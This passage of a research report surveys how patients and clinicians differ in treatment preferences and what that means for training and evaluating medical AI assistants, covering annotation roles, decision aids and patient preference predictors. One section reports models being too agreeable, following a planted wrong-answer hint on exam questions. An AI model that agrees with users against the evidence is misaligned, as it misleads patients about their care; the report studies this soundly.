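| 6 months | 86% | 79% | 89% | 76% |
| 12 months | 97% | 93% | 100% | 88% |

Patients were more than twice as likely as physicians to accept treatment for one extra month, yet slightly less likely to accept it for a year. The patients differed more from each other than the physicians did, rather than simply wanting more treatment. A Canadian survey about taking a hormone-blocking drug for five years after breast cancer found the same pattern. About 30% of the patients would continue for a gain in survival of less than 1%, and 17% wanted a gain of more than 20%. None of the 40 physicians gave either answer.

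Some of this spread may be noise, because a person who misreads a percentage can give an extreme answer in either direction. But in the lymphoma experiment described earlier, physicians failed the consistency checks about as often as patients did, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the spread.

In some studies, though, patients are willing to tolerate less than physicians are. In a small German study of melanoma, 83% of physicians but only 56% of patients preferred 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects to 8 weeks with mild ones. In an Australian study of rectal cancer, patients would give up 34% of their remaining life expectancy to avoid an operation that leaves a permanent stoma, while physicians would give up only 14%. An assistant trained to assume that patients tolerate more than their doctors do would misjudge both groups of patients.

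In lung cancer, patients' and physicians' priorities look more alike. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, reviewed 18 discrete choice experiments, only five of which included physicians. In all five, physicians gave most weight to a health outcome, usually how long the treatment holds the cancer back. Patients also gave most weight to a health outcome in ten of the 12 studies with usable rankings, and put cost first in the other two.

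Wang and colleagues also note that side effects often ranked last for patients. This is probably partly because of how researchers design these experiments. Of the 115 attributes in the 18 studies, 65 described side effects and 26 described how well the treatment works. When a study lists rash, fatigue, nausea and diarrhoea separately, each can rank below survival even if the four together matter more.

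### Cost and diabetes drugs

The largest direct comparison concerns type 2 diabetes. In *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,784 patients and 168 physicians in China the same kind of choice between two drugs to use when a first drug no longer controls blood sugar. Here are some of the weights they estimated.

| Feature | Patients | Physicians |
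|---|---|---|
| Largest cut in blood sugar instead of the smallest | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| No risk of dangerously low blood sugar instead of a 30% risk | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Protects the heart | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Each extra 100 yuan a month | −0.40 | −0.11 |

As in any choice experiment, it is safer to compare ratios within each column than numbers across a row. Patients valued the largest cut in blood sugar 1.4 times as much as heart protection, while physicians valued it only 0.4 times as much as heart protection.

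Patients and physicians differ most on money. Xiang and colleagues calculate that heart protection was worth 277 yuan (US$39) a month to patients and 864 yuan (US$121) to physicians. They interpret this gap as physicians overestimating what patients will pay, although their methods section defines the physicians' figure as what they think is reasonable for patients to pay, not what they predict patients will pay. The physicians' figure is also an extrapolation, because the highest price in the survey was 600 yuan.

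Cost ranked first for patients, with 32% of the total importance. That share depends on the range of prices as well as on patients' preferences. If the highest price had been 200 yuan, the same weights would have given cost a share of about 13%, behind blood sugar, both kinds of side effect and heart protection. The range was realistic, though, since more than three quarters of the patients reported paying between 50 and 600 yuan a month.

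The patients also fell into distinct groups. The largest, at 31%, chose almost entirely on price, and rural patients were more likely to belong to it. No group of physicians matched it, although 13% of physicians also gave cost the most weight. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may not fully understand the long-term risks, and recommend better education. That may be true of some, but a farmer who understands the drug's benefits may still be unable to afford 400 yuan a month.

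### Doctors who predict what patients want

Doctors may know what their patients want even when they want something different themselves. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* (2013), Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues showed 131 German physicians eight pairs of HIV treatments and asked which treatment in each pair their patients would choose. They compared the answers with those of 218 patients who had seen the same pairs in an earlier study. The table rescales the weights so that the most important feature in each column scores 10.

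| Feature | Patients | Physicians' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Other people can't see that the patient is ill | 10 | 10 |
| Less diarrhoea and nausea | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| The patient can take part in social life | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Greatest increase in life expectancy | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| No more than three tablets a day | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Long-term side effects unlikely | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The physicians knew that hiding their HIV mattered far more to patients than any other feature in the experiment. They were less accurate about some features outside it. Patients gave 90 points out of 100 to a drug that doesn't lead to resistance, while physicians expected them to give it 60.

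These physicians were well placed to predict what patients wanted. For the study, which the drug company Janssen-Cilag funded, Mühlbacher and colleagues deliberately recruited doctors with many HIV patients, and 85% had treated at least 50 in the past year. People with HIV in Germany were also unusually well informed and had often known their doctor for years. And the physicians only had to predict the average preference. A doctor can get the average exactly right and still be wrong about an individual patient, especially if patients vary as much as they did in the breast cancer surveys.

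Even so, a developer could use this result by asking physicians "Which reply would this patient choose if she understood both?" instead of "Which reply is better?", which encourages them to apply their own values. The developer can then check their predictions against what a sample of real patients choose, and rely on the physicians who predict well.

### Rating the same AI answers

Patients and clinicians may disagree about AI answers simply because they notice different things. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each answer 30 questions that people had posted to a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, but the two groups rated different qualities.

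| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

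The physicians clearly thought ChatGPT's answers were the most accurate and complete. Lay people trusted all three models about equally, but their ranking of the models by ease of understanding was the exact reverse of the physicians' ranking by accuracy. Training a model on ease of understanding alone would have pushed it towards the answers that physicians thought least accurate.

Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as showing little separation between the models. This is true of trust, but not of whether an answer gave clear steps to take. On that question, the lay ratings were further apart than the physicians' accuracy ratings and put the models in the same order. So lay people noticed something that physicians also valued when the question was concrete, but much less when they were asked whether an answer sounded reliable.

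The pattern is similar among individual answers from the same model. Lay trust rose with physician-rated accuracy for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT (0.03). These figures are rough because there were only 30 answers per model. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old, were mostly students or graduates, and judged answers to other people's problems. Someone who has the symptoms might read more carefully, or might only want reassurance.

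A second study seems to show a wider split. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had experts and patients rate answers taken from US government health websites and from doctors' replies to patients on a consultation site. Experts gave the human-written answers in both sets a perfect 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave the website answers 2.50 for trust and 2.10 for how easy they were to understand.

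The perfect scores deserve suspicion, as they do not vary on any criterion in either set. The questionnaire the experts filled in describes only model-written answers, and Barone and colleagues do not say whether the experts scored the human answers or whether those answers served as a fixed standard. One passage also mentions "simulated expert assessment", although the tables label the ratings as human.

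Very few experts also seem to have rated the answers. Some answers have a mean accuracy of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which is possible on a five-point scale only if there were two experts and one gave a 1 and the other a 5. Another entry, a mean of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, is impossible on that scale. The expert scores are therefore weak evidence.

The patients' ratings are more useful. Patients rated their trust in the doctors' replies on the consultation site at 4.60, so they did not object to answers written by doctors. They disliked the website answers, which were written for a reference page and scored 2.50 for trust. When models rewrote those answers in plainer language, with instructions to keep the meaning identical, trust rose to between 4.50 and 4.70. If the models followed those instructions, the wording alone caused the rise.

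### Answers that agree too readily

If wording can earn that much trust, a developer who trains on users' approval may get an assistant that is pleasant to read but wrong. Training on approval is also risky because people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Suppose a user with a cough writes that she needs antibiotics. One reply agrees, and another explains that most coughs come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. Suppose 70% of users in her position prefer the first reply.

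Under the earlier assumptions for the two knee replies (a β of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to write either), the odds after training are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of agreeing. If doctors rated the same pair and mostly chose the other reply, training would push the model just as hard towards it.

Current models can be too agreeable. Afolabi and colleagues gave the same three models 100 medical exam questions and added a line to each naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint just as often whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

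This experiment doesn't show that training on approval is the cause. Afolabi and colleagues had no versions of the models from before that training to compare. Developers also train models to follow instructions and treat statements in a prompt as true, and a line stating the correct answer looks like information rather than a patient's hope. A better test would train two copies of one model, one on patients' votes and the other on clinicians', and then have simulated patients state mistaken beliefs with varying confidence. If the copy trained on patients' votes agreed with those beliefs more often, the votes would be the likely cause.

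### What people say they want from medical AI

When researchers ask directly, people say they care most about whether medical AI works. Zhang and colleagues' review of choice experiments on medical AI covers 30 uses of the technology, such as screening and diagnosis. Effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of them. Researchers often included the format of the AI's results, but it ranked last in nine.

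This seems to conflict with the finding that lay raters trust a well-written answer whether or not it is accurate. The results probably differ because participants in a choice experiment are told how accurate each option is, while people reading a reply have to guess. Someone who values accuracy above everything else can still pick the wrong reply because it is better written. In that case, their stated preference is a better guide to what they want than their vote.

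These experiments mostly measure people's preferences about a tool or service, such as who should check an AI's reading of a scan, so they provide little evidence about what the advice itself should contain. A patient who says she wants an accurate assistant, for example, hasn't said whether it should favour surgery or exercise for her knee. Zhang and colleagues also found that usability mattered more for AI that supports decisions than for other clinical uses, so the results for screening may not carry over to an assistant.

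### Three jobs an annotator can do

When patients and clinicians differ, which group a developer should follow depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the developer believes they are right.

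| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who will judge as the developer would | Experts for facts, a representative sample for opinions | A random or representative sample of the population |
| Example of a question | Does this reply follow our policy on emergencies? | Is this dose right? | Should the assistant be allowed to give this advice? |
| How to check the answers | Compare them with the developer's own | For facts, see whether annotators agree | Agreement is not a test, since people may reasonably differ |
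| If the developer disagrees | Overrule the annotators | Treat their view as a reason to reconsider | Normally accept the decision |

Developers can easily confuse the role of checking an answer with the role of deciding a policy, because people may do both by clicking the same button. ClinAlign may have made this mistake by letting physicians outvote the original users, who might have been judging clarity.

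Coyne argues that a company does not give a single annotator authority just by hiring her. Authority requires a group that represents the people affected and a developer that has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. By that standard, the 262 physicians behind HealthBench had no authority to decide how patients should weigh pain against surgery, however good their medical evidence was.

One objection is that annotators can't have authority over a company that writes their instructions and pays them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison is a little generous, because a law usually protects such an agency, while a company can dissolve a panel whose decisions it dislikes. To convince people that a panel has authority, a developer would at least have to publish the panel's decisions and give its reasons whenever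 it ignores one.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate questions and choose the right role for each. For medical advice, four questions cover most of what matters: whether an answer is correct, is clear, makes the right trade-off for the patient, and makes fair use of resources others also need.

### Is the answer correct?

On questions of medical fact, clinicians' judgements should usually count most, as evidence of what is correct. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, lay people's trust was barely related to accuracy for two of the three models, and nobody can tell that a dose is wrong from how an answer reads. When doctors disagree about a fact, the developer has to find out why, and asking patients to decide between them wouldn't help.

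Patients know some facts that their doctors don't. Someone who has had dialysis for years can say how tired people feel the evening after a session, and may notice when an answer makes dialysis sound easier than it is. The physicians who underestimated how much HIV patients worry about resistance might have made a similar mistake about patients' daily lives. Developers should therefore choose annotators for what they know about the question, and a medical degree is only one sign of that knowledge.

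Reliable evidence should overrule clinicians even when they have the most influence. If nine out of ten doctors approve a dose that a reliable trial shows is dangerous, the developer should follow the trial. No group has authority, in Coyne's sense, over facts. If a perfectly representative panel voted that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the combination would still raise patients' risk of bleeding.

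### Is the answer clear?

Readers should judge how clear an answer is, since physicians can only guess how it reads to someone else. Asking readers what they would do next and when they would call a doctor is a better test than asking whether the answer is easy to understand, because a short answer that leaves out a warning is easy to understand. Afolabi and colleagues' lay raters were most discerning when judging whether an answer gave clear steps. The readers must also include people who find medical text difficult, which a sample of young graduates does not.

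Clinicians should keep the right to reject wording that is clearer but less accurate. Barone and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to check that their rewritten answers kept the original meaning, but they acknowledge that it can miss a wrong dose or an omitted detail. It would be sensible for clinicians to approve the content first, then for readers to choose between versions of the wording, and then for clinicians to check the chosen version.

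The weight given to readers' preference for a comforting tone needs a similar limit. Barone and colleagues asked patients whether the tone felt "supportive and reassuring". That is a fair question about an answer on living with diabetes, but the most reassuring answer for someone with crushing chest pain may be the worst one.

### Is the trade-off right for this patient?

The patient has the best claim to decide whether to have chemotherapy, because she will live with the result. Her claim doesn't depend on being typical of other patients, whereas a panel can speak for a population only if it is representative. In the US survey, 58% of patients would refuse six months of chemotherapy that gave them one more month of life, but that is no reason for her to refuse it.

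Other patients' preferences are therefore only evidence about what she might want. They are useful for choosing a default when she hasn't said anything, and for deciding which outcomes an assistant should mention. They are better evidence than a physician's own preferences, which in the breast cancer surveys covered a much narrower range than patients' did. Finding out what a particular patient wants is a separate problem for an assistant.

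Many clinicians would object that patients choose between outcomes they have never experienced. An oncologist has watched hundreds of people go through chemotherapy, including some who wished they had stopped earlier, while a newly diagnosed patient has to imagine it. Patients may also be too hopeful. Zhang and colleagues' cancer review cites research suggesting that patients often expect to do better than average, which would make them accept harsh treatment for a small average gain.

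This is a serious objection, but much of it concerns facts that an assistant can tell the patient, such as how often people stop chemotherapy early, how they feel in the third month and how many regret it. Clinicians are good sources for these facts. Once the patient knows them, the oncologist's experience gives him no further right to decide how much a month of life is worth to her.

Clinicians' experience is also partial. They see people in hospital more than at home, and may see more of the patients whose treatment went badly than of those who recovered and stopped coming. In the rectal cancer study, physicians would give up less life than patients would to avoid the operation with a stoma, so seeing consequences up close doesn't always make people more cautious about treatment.

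A developer could instead ask people who have already had the treatment. They know what it is like, but those who died can't answer, and the cancer review points out that survivors tend to favour the treatment they received, partly because they adapt and partly because they prefer to think they chose well. Someone who dreaded a stoma may find after two years that it bothers her very little. It isn't obvious which of her views should count for more, and more data wouldn't settle it. An assistant can tell a new patient that many people adapt and let her decide how much weight to give that.

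Clinicians keep the final say on which options are reasonable. A patient's right to choose between those options doesn't oblige a surgeon to perform an operation that will only do harm, and an assistant shouldn't recommend one just because a patient asks for it. Whether an option is reasonable is mostly a question of correctness, so clinicians should answer it separately from any question about trade-offs.

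### Is it a fair use of shared resources?

Some advice places a burden on people other than the patient. If an assistant sends one more person in every thousand to hospital unnecessarily, and 300 million people a week use it for health questions, that is up to 300,000 extra visits a week. Each patient may reasonably prefer the cautious advice, because she gets the benefit while the longer waits are shared among everyone at the hospital. Unnecessary antibiotics also affect others, by encouraging resistant bacteria that infect other people.

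A representative group of the public has the best claim to decide this, because the decision affects everyone who uses the same hospitals or pays for them. Neither the patient nor her doctor has a special right to decide it alone. Clinicians and health economists should supply the evidence, such as how long a patient with a heart attack waits to be seen when the emergency department is full.

The little evidence in the cancer review suggests that patients are not too self-interested to take part. In the German melanoma study, 30 physicians and 30 patients said how they would spend €100,000. Only 4% of the patients would have spent it on ipilimumab, an expensive drug for their own disease, compared with 3% of physicians. The patients split evenly between skin screening and prevention. Physicians also favoured prevention, but 21% of them chose palliative care, compared with 4% of patients.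 The question was hypothetical and the samples were tiny.

The best argument against giving the public the last word is that majorities can neglect people with rare or unpopular conditions. Coyne notes that a developer may need to give minority groups extra weight when counting votes, and that choosing the right rule for counting them is a moral question that can't be settled by vote. A panel could also be bound by limits set in advance, such as a rule that the assistant must never try to save money by discouraging someone with a likely emergency from seeking care.

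A panel run by a company would also compete with institutions that already make these decisions. Where a national health service has decided who should get dabigatran, an assistant used in that country should explain the rule and not quietly apply a different one. Many countries have no such rule for most questions, so a developer may have to choose a number, such as how many needless referrals to accept for each emergency caught. The developer should publish that number for each country.

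## Should the assistant ask each patient instead?

Even in a perfectly representative survey, the majority's preference can be wrong for the person who is asking. An assistant that gave every breast cancer patient the majority's answer on chemotherapy would be wrong for a large minority. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the patients want different things.

One could therefore argue that developers should stop training trade-offs into the assistant. They would still teach it facts, such as how often people stop chemotherapy early, and how to behave, such as asking before it recommends anything. The patient would make the trade-off in the conversation, so nobody else would have to decide what a month of life is worth.

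This works only if patients can say what they value, the assistant asks them, and its advice changes with the answer.

### Can patients say what they value?

People often form a preference only when asked for one, so a patient who is simply asked "What matters to you?" may give an answer they would abandon the next day. Clinics can partly address this with decision aids. *Development of a decision support intervention for family members of adults* describes these as booklets, videos or web tools that explain the options and their benefits and harms, without encouraging any particular choice.

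Some aids also include a values clarification exercise. In the most structured kind, multicriteria decision analysis, the patient divides points among the things she cares about, and the tool multiplies those points by scores for how well each option does on each of those things. In this invented example, two people from the start of this report, the hill walker and the person nursing a sick husband, each have ten points to divide.

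| Criterion | Surgery | Exercise | Walker's points | Carer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain in a year's time | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Able to look after someone this spring | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Low risk of serious complications | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

For the walker, surgery totals 54 + 2 + 21 = 77 and exercise totals 69. For the carer, surgery totals 46 and exercise 79. Clinicians and trials supply the two columns of scores, and the patient supplies only her points.

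Trials of decision aids are encouraging. *The Meaning of Screening* summarises a 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review covered 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised knowledge scores by 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included an exercise for clarifying them. The reviewers found no sign that aids made people more anxious or more likely to regret their decision.

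The exercises themselves have a smaller effect. *Clarifying Values*, a review of trials of 43 such methods, found that explicit exercises cut the share of people who chose against their own values by 4 percentage points. Multicriteria analysis did best, but this measure may favor it, because a carer who has just seen her points add up to 79 for exercise can easily make a choice that matches them. Still, the trials support the view that most people can say something useful about their values if someone first tells them what the options involve.

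### Will the assistant ask?

Language models tend to answer rather than ask. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, models that could decline recommended an option in about 99% of responses, although the cases already stated what the patient wanted, so the models had less reason to ask.

Training can make models better at asking questions. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, identify six attributes of a good clinical question. Like any question, it should be clear, focused and answerable by the person being asked. It should also be medically accurate, help narrow down the diagnosis, and avoid leading the patient towards a particular one.

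The researchers collected about 17,000 exchanges from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, keeping those in which someone had asked the patient a follow-up question. For a sample of those questions, a language model wrote one version that was better on a single attribute and one that was worse. For focus, it might replace a question about breast cancer in the family with one about whether any relative had been ill. A model then checked the pairs and removed those in which the change hadn't worked. The researchers used the remaining pairs, about 80,000, to train two small Llama models with DPO, and the smaller one also with reinforcement learning.

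The models were tested on 302 multiple-choice health problems with a simulated patient who gave more information when asked. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

| Training | Smaller model (3B) | Larger model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Pairs labelled only "better" and "worse" | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Pairs for each of the six attributes (DPO) | 87.8% | 88.1% |

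The larger model made 57% fewer errors than before training. Most of that gain came from imitating people's questions. With the attributes, it solved only about seven more of the 302 problems than with the simple labels. The attributes mattered more for the smaller model. Medical experts preferred the smaller model's questions to the untrained model's 59.4% of the time, whichever kind of pairs it had learned from.

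None of the six attributes concerns what the patient wants. A question such as "Could you manage without driving for six weeks?" doesn't help narrow down a diagnosis, so training on these attributes doesn't particularly encourage a model to ask it. A developer could add a seventh attribute for whether the answer could change which reasonable option suits the patient. The developer would also need to change the test, for example by giving simulated patients values that they mention only when asked and scoring whether the final advice fits those values.

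### Does the advice change with the answer?

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* is the most direct test. Software searched 98,759 notes from encounters with patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, and turned 22 of them into short cases. The main experiment used only two of these cases. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended with one of 13 statements. Twelve expressed opposing values, two on each of six themes, such as wanting the safest option or being willing to take risks. The thirteenth said the patient had stated no preference. Four models answered every combination once, for 104 answers in total, and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

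The models always acknowledged the patient's values but moved their ratings by only half a point to one point on average, and sometimes moved them the wrong way or not at all. Eight of the statements about values should have pushed the advice in a clear direction. DeepSeek-R1 followed all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed six, and Gemini 3 Pro followed five. Statements about risk had the largest effect, at about 1.2 points.

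The small shifts are hard to interpret, although the paper treats them as a form of misalignment. The text reports them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the paper's own index works out to 13% to 27%. The maximum is four points, and a model could move that far only if it started at one end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3, so it could move at most two points, and its average shift of 1.1 was more than half of that. Four of the 12 values, such as wanting a simple plan, gave no reason to expect a more or less aggressive recommendation. Nobody established how far the advice should have moved. Someone with chest discomfort, for example, probably needs much the same first tests whatever they think of natural remedies.

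The models' different starting points are more worrying. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2.0. That gap is larger than any model's average shift in response to a patient's values, so the choice of model may have mattered more than what the patient said. But the models rated their own advice and may have used the scale differently.

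A developer could also try to convey someone's priorities through examples. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs of invented patients, and compared their choices with his own. He then showed them 100 of his decisions on other pairs and repeated the test. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was low both times. It rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each figure averages three runs that varied about as much as these changes, so the examples may have made no real difference.

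*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that this kind of failure doesn't always come from a lack of information. Language models that saw 20 of a person's decisions got little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of them correctly, or 76% when people could also be undecided.

Models do better when someone states the priority outright. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly, then inferred from each model's decisions the ratio it had applied. They used the same arithmetic as the earlier triage example, by which a model given a ratio of ten to one should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above one in 11.

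GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's models did so when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their answers in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to one. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models without reasoning hardly adjusted theirs. When nobody stated a ratio, each model applied its own, which varied between models and even with how long the same model reasoned.

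Yamin and colleagues use this to reinterpret a well-known failure of ChatGPT Health, which in an earlier test recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking the same patients by risk. Telling it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without more needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from the trade-off between missed emergencies and needless referrals, not from a lack of medical knowledge. The evidence on clear emergencies is thin, since the 64 cases appear to be 16 variations on each of four basic cases, and the researchers could not test the product itself.

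These results don't contradict Kohane's, because the models are two years newer and the task is different. Together they suggest that a developer should have the assistant state a patient's priority explicitly before it makes a recommendation, rather than rely on it to infer the priority from hints. But patients don't talk in ratios. A patient who says "I'd rather not go to hospital unless I really have to" could mean almost any ratio. The assistant could ask whether she would go if there were a one in 20 chance of something serious. If that is the lowest chance at which she would go, she considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as a wasted trip.

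### What an assistant could take over from a decision aid

A decision aid covers only the decision it was designed for. An assistant could explain the options for decisions that have no aid, answer questions, and notice when the patient has misunderstood a risk. It could also ask about her values in words that suit her.

Developers may not want to leave the weighing of options to the model. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* reports a further test of GPT-5.2 on one case. Asking the model to score each option on several criteria raised the number of statements it followed from four to five out of eight, a difference too small to rely on. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering did not help. Ordinary software, by contrast, can do the multiplication in the knee table without mistakes. Yamin and colleagues suggest a similar split for triage, in which the model estimates the probability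 of an emergency and a fixed threshold outside the model determines whether to refer.

Clinicians should still supply the scores for each option. If an assistant overstates how much pain remains after a year of exercise, the carer's total will be wrong even though her points are right.

An assistant that informs people can also steer them. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026), 189 patients with advanced cancer in an emergency department read advice written by a senior clinician, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The chatbots' advice was no worse than the clinician's at changing what the patients wanted, within the margin the researchers had set. Because every patient read advice, the comparison doesn't show how much any of it changed their minds. It also doesn't show whether the changes were good. Changing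 preferences is an odd measure of advice, because a decision aid is supposed to help people find out what they want, and a patient who moves towards the assistant's default has not necessarily done that.

One safeguard is for the assistant to ask about values before recommending anything, then explain how the answer affected its advice. It might tell the carer that it suggests exercise because she can't spend the spring recovering from surgery, but that surgery would fit better if someone else could look after her husband. She can then correct any misunderstanding or ring her sister to ask for help.

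### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

An assistant can't ask a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia, so a relative usually has to decide as the patient would have. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Like most people, she left no instructions. According to their review, relatives guess the patient's preference only slightly better than chance, even in research conditions.

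In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. It would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use the answers of people similar to a patient to predict what that patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, education and religion among the characteristics associated with treatment preferences. Critics objected that predicting a woman's preferences from her age and religion doesn't respect her own reasons, even if the prediction is correct. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on what the patient has written or chosen, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and perhaps discrete choice experiments completed while she was well.

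Tests so far cover only parts of this idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and predicted better than the people's partners did. But they predicted the answer to only one question, and they were not language models trained on anyone's emails. The 70.6% is also hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. If, for example, 65% of people wanted resuscitation, always answering "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

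In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, three experts scored a language model's advice for 50 invented scenarios. The advice averaged 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project is developing a system that learns a person's priorities by taking them through scenarios. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested their own detailed prototype.

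That article also answers critics who question the predictor's accuracy. They point out that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, that it may fall back on the most common view in its original training data, and that nobody can check a prediction with the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives have similar weaknesses, and that researchers can test a predictor on healthy people who can say whether it is right. They originally argued that a predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives. They now concede that such a small improvement may not justify the cost, though one that only matches relatives' accuracy could still help patients who have no relatives.

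The predictor raises a worry about consent because someone would have to go through the patient's private messages. Earp and colleagues would ideally get her permission in advance and run the model on a local computer, so that no data leave it. If she never gave permission, a relative could give it, or the predictor could use only what she had published. But a person organised enough to give permission in advance could have written down her wishes at the same time. The predictor would still be useful to her in situations her instructions didn't cover.

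The objection about authenticity is that people present a polished version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this when a doctor asks about their wishes with the family in the room, and that the predictor can use other sources. Their reply is fair, but it means that no source is free of the problem.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic objection. If the patient's files contain a clear statement of what she wanted, her family should read it, along with its date and whom she was writing to, because fine-tuning discards these details. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model will guess from what similar people want, perhaps inferring from her takeaway orders and taste for horror films that she would refuse life support. The answer would sound like her in both cases. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that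 finds the patient's own relevant statements and shows them word for word.

That is the better tool when a clear statement exists, and it makes mistakes easier to spot. But the argument gives too little weight to patterns in a person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, 20 decisions were enough to predict most of a person's other decisions, although a relative who read them might not have seen the pattern. A predictor fitted to choices the patient made for this purpose would be based on her own values, even if she had never stated them.

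The predictor's most promising use may be before the patient loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. She could fix a wrong guess in a few minutes, and her family would have a document that she had read.

### What surveys of many people are still for

Even a very good assistant needs to know something about patients in general. It needs defaults for people who won't or can't answer. Take the two halves of the triage survey, one of which would accept 60 needless referrals to avoid a missed emergency and the other fewer than seven. Suppose a user with a 10% chance of an emergency hasn't said which half she belongs to. Measure the harm in needless referrals:

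| User | Expected harm if told to stay at home | Expected harm if referred |
|---|---|---|
| From the cautious half | 0.1 × 60 = 6.0 | 0.9 |
| From the other half | 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.7 | 0.9 |

Wrongly telling a cautious user to stay at home leaves her worse off by 5.1, while wrongly referring someone from the other half leaves them worse off by only 0.2. The assistant should therefore refer by default, even if cautious people were a small minority. This assumes that a needless trip is equally bad for everyone, which a survey could check. Yamin and colleagues likewise recommend that a system that doesn't know the user's priorities should either ask or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

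Surveys can also help set limits on how far a stated preference may change the advice. A user who hates hospitals should still hear that his symptoms look like a heart attack. Someone has to decide how likely a heart attack must be before the assistant mentions it regardless of what he has told it. He is in no position to work through that question while he has symptoms, but people who are well can consider it in advance.

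Surveys show which questions are worth a patient's time. The assistant shouldn't delay a referral to ask a question if both halves of the triage survey's respondents would want the referral, but where they disagree, a quick question could change the advice. Because so many patients in the Chinese diabetes study chose mainly by price, an assistant discussing those drugs should ask early what the patient can afford.

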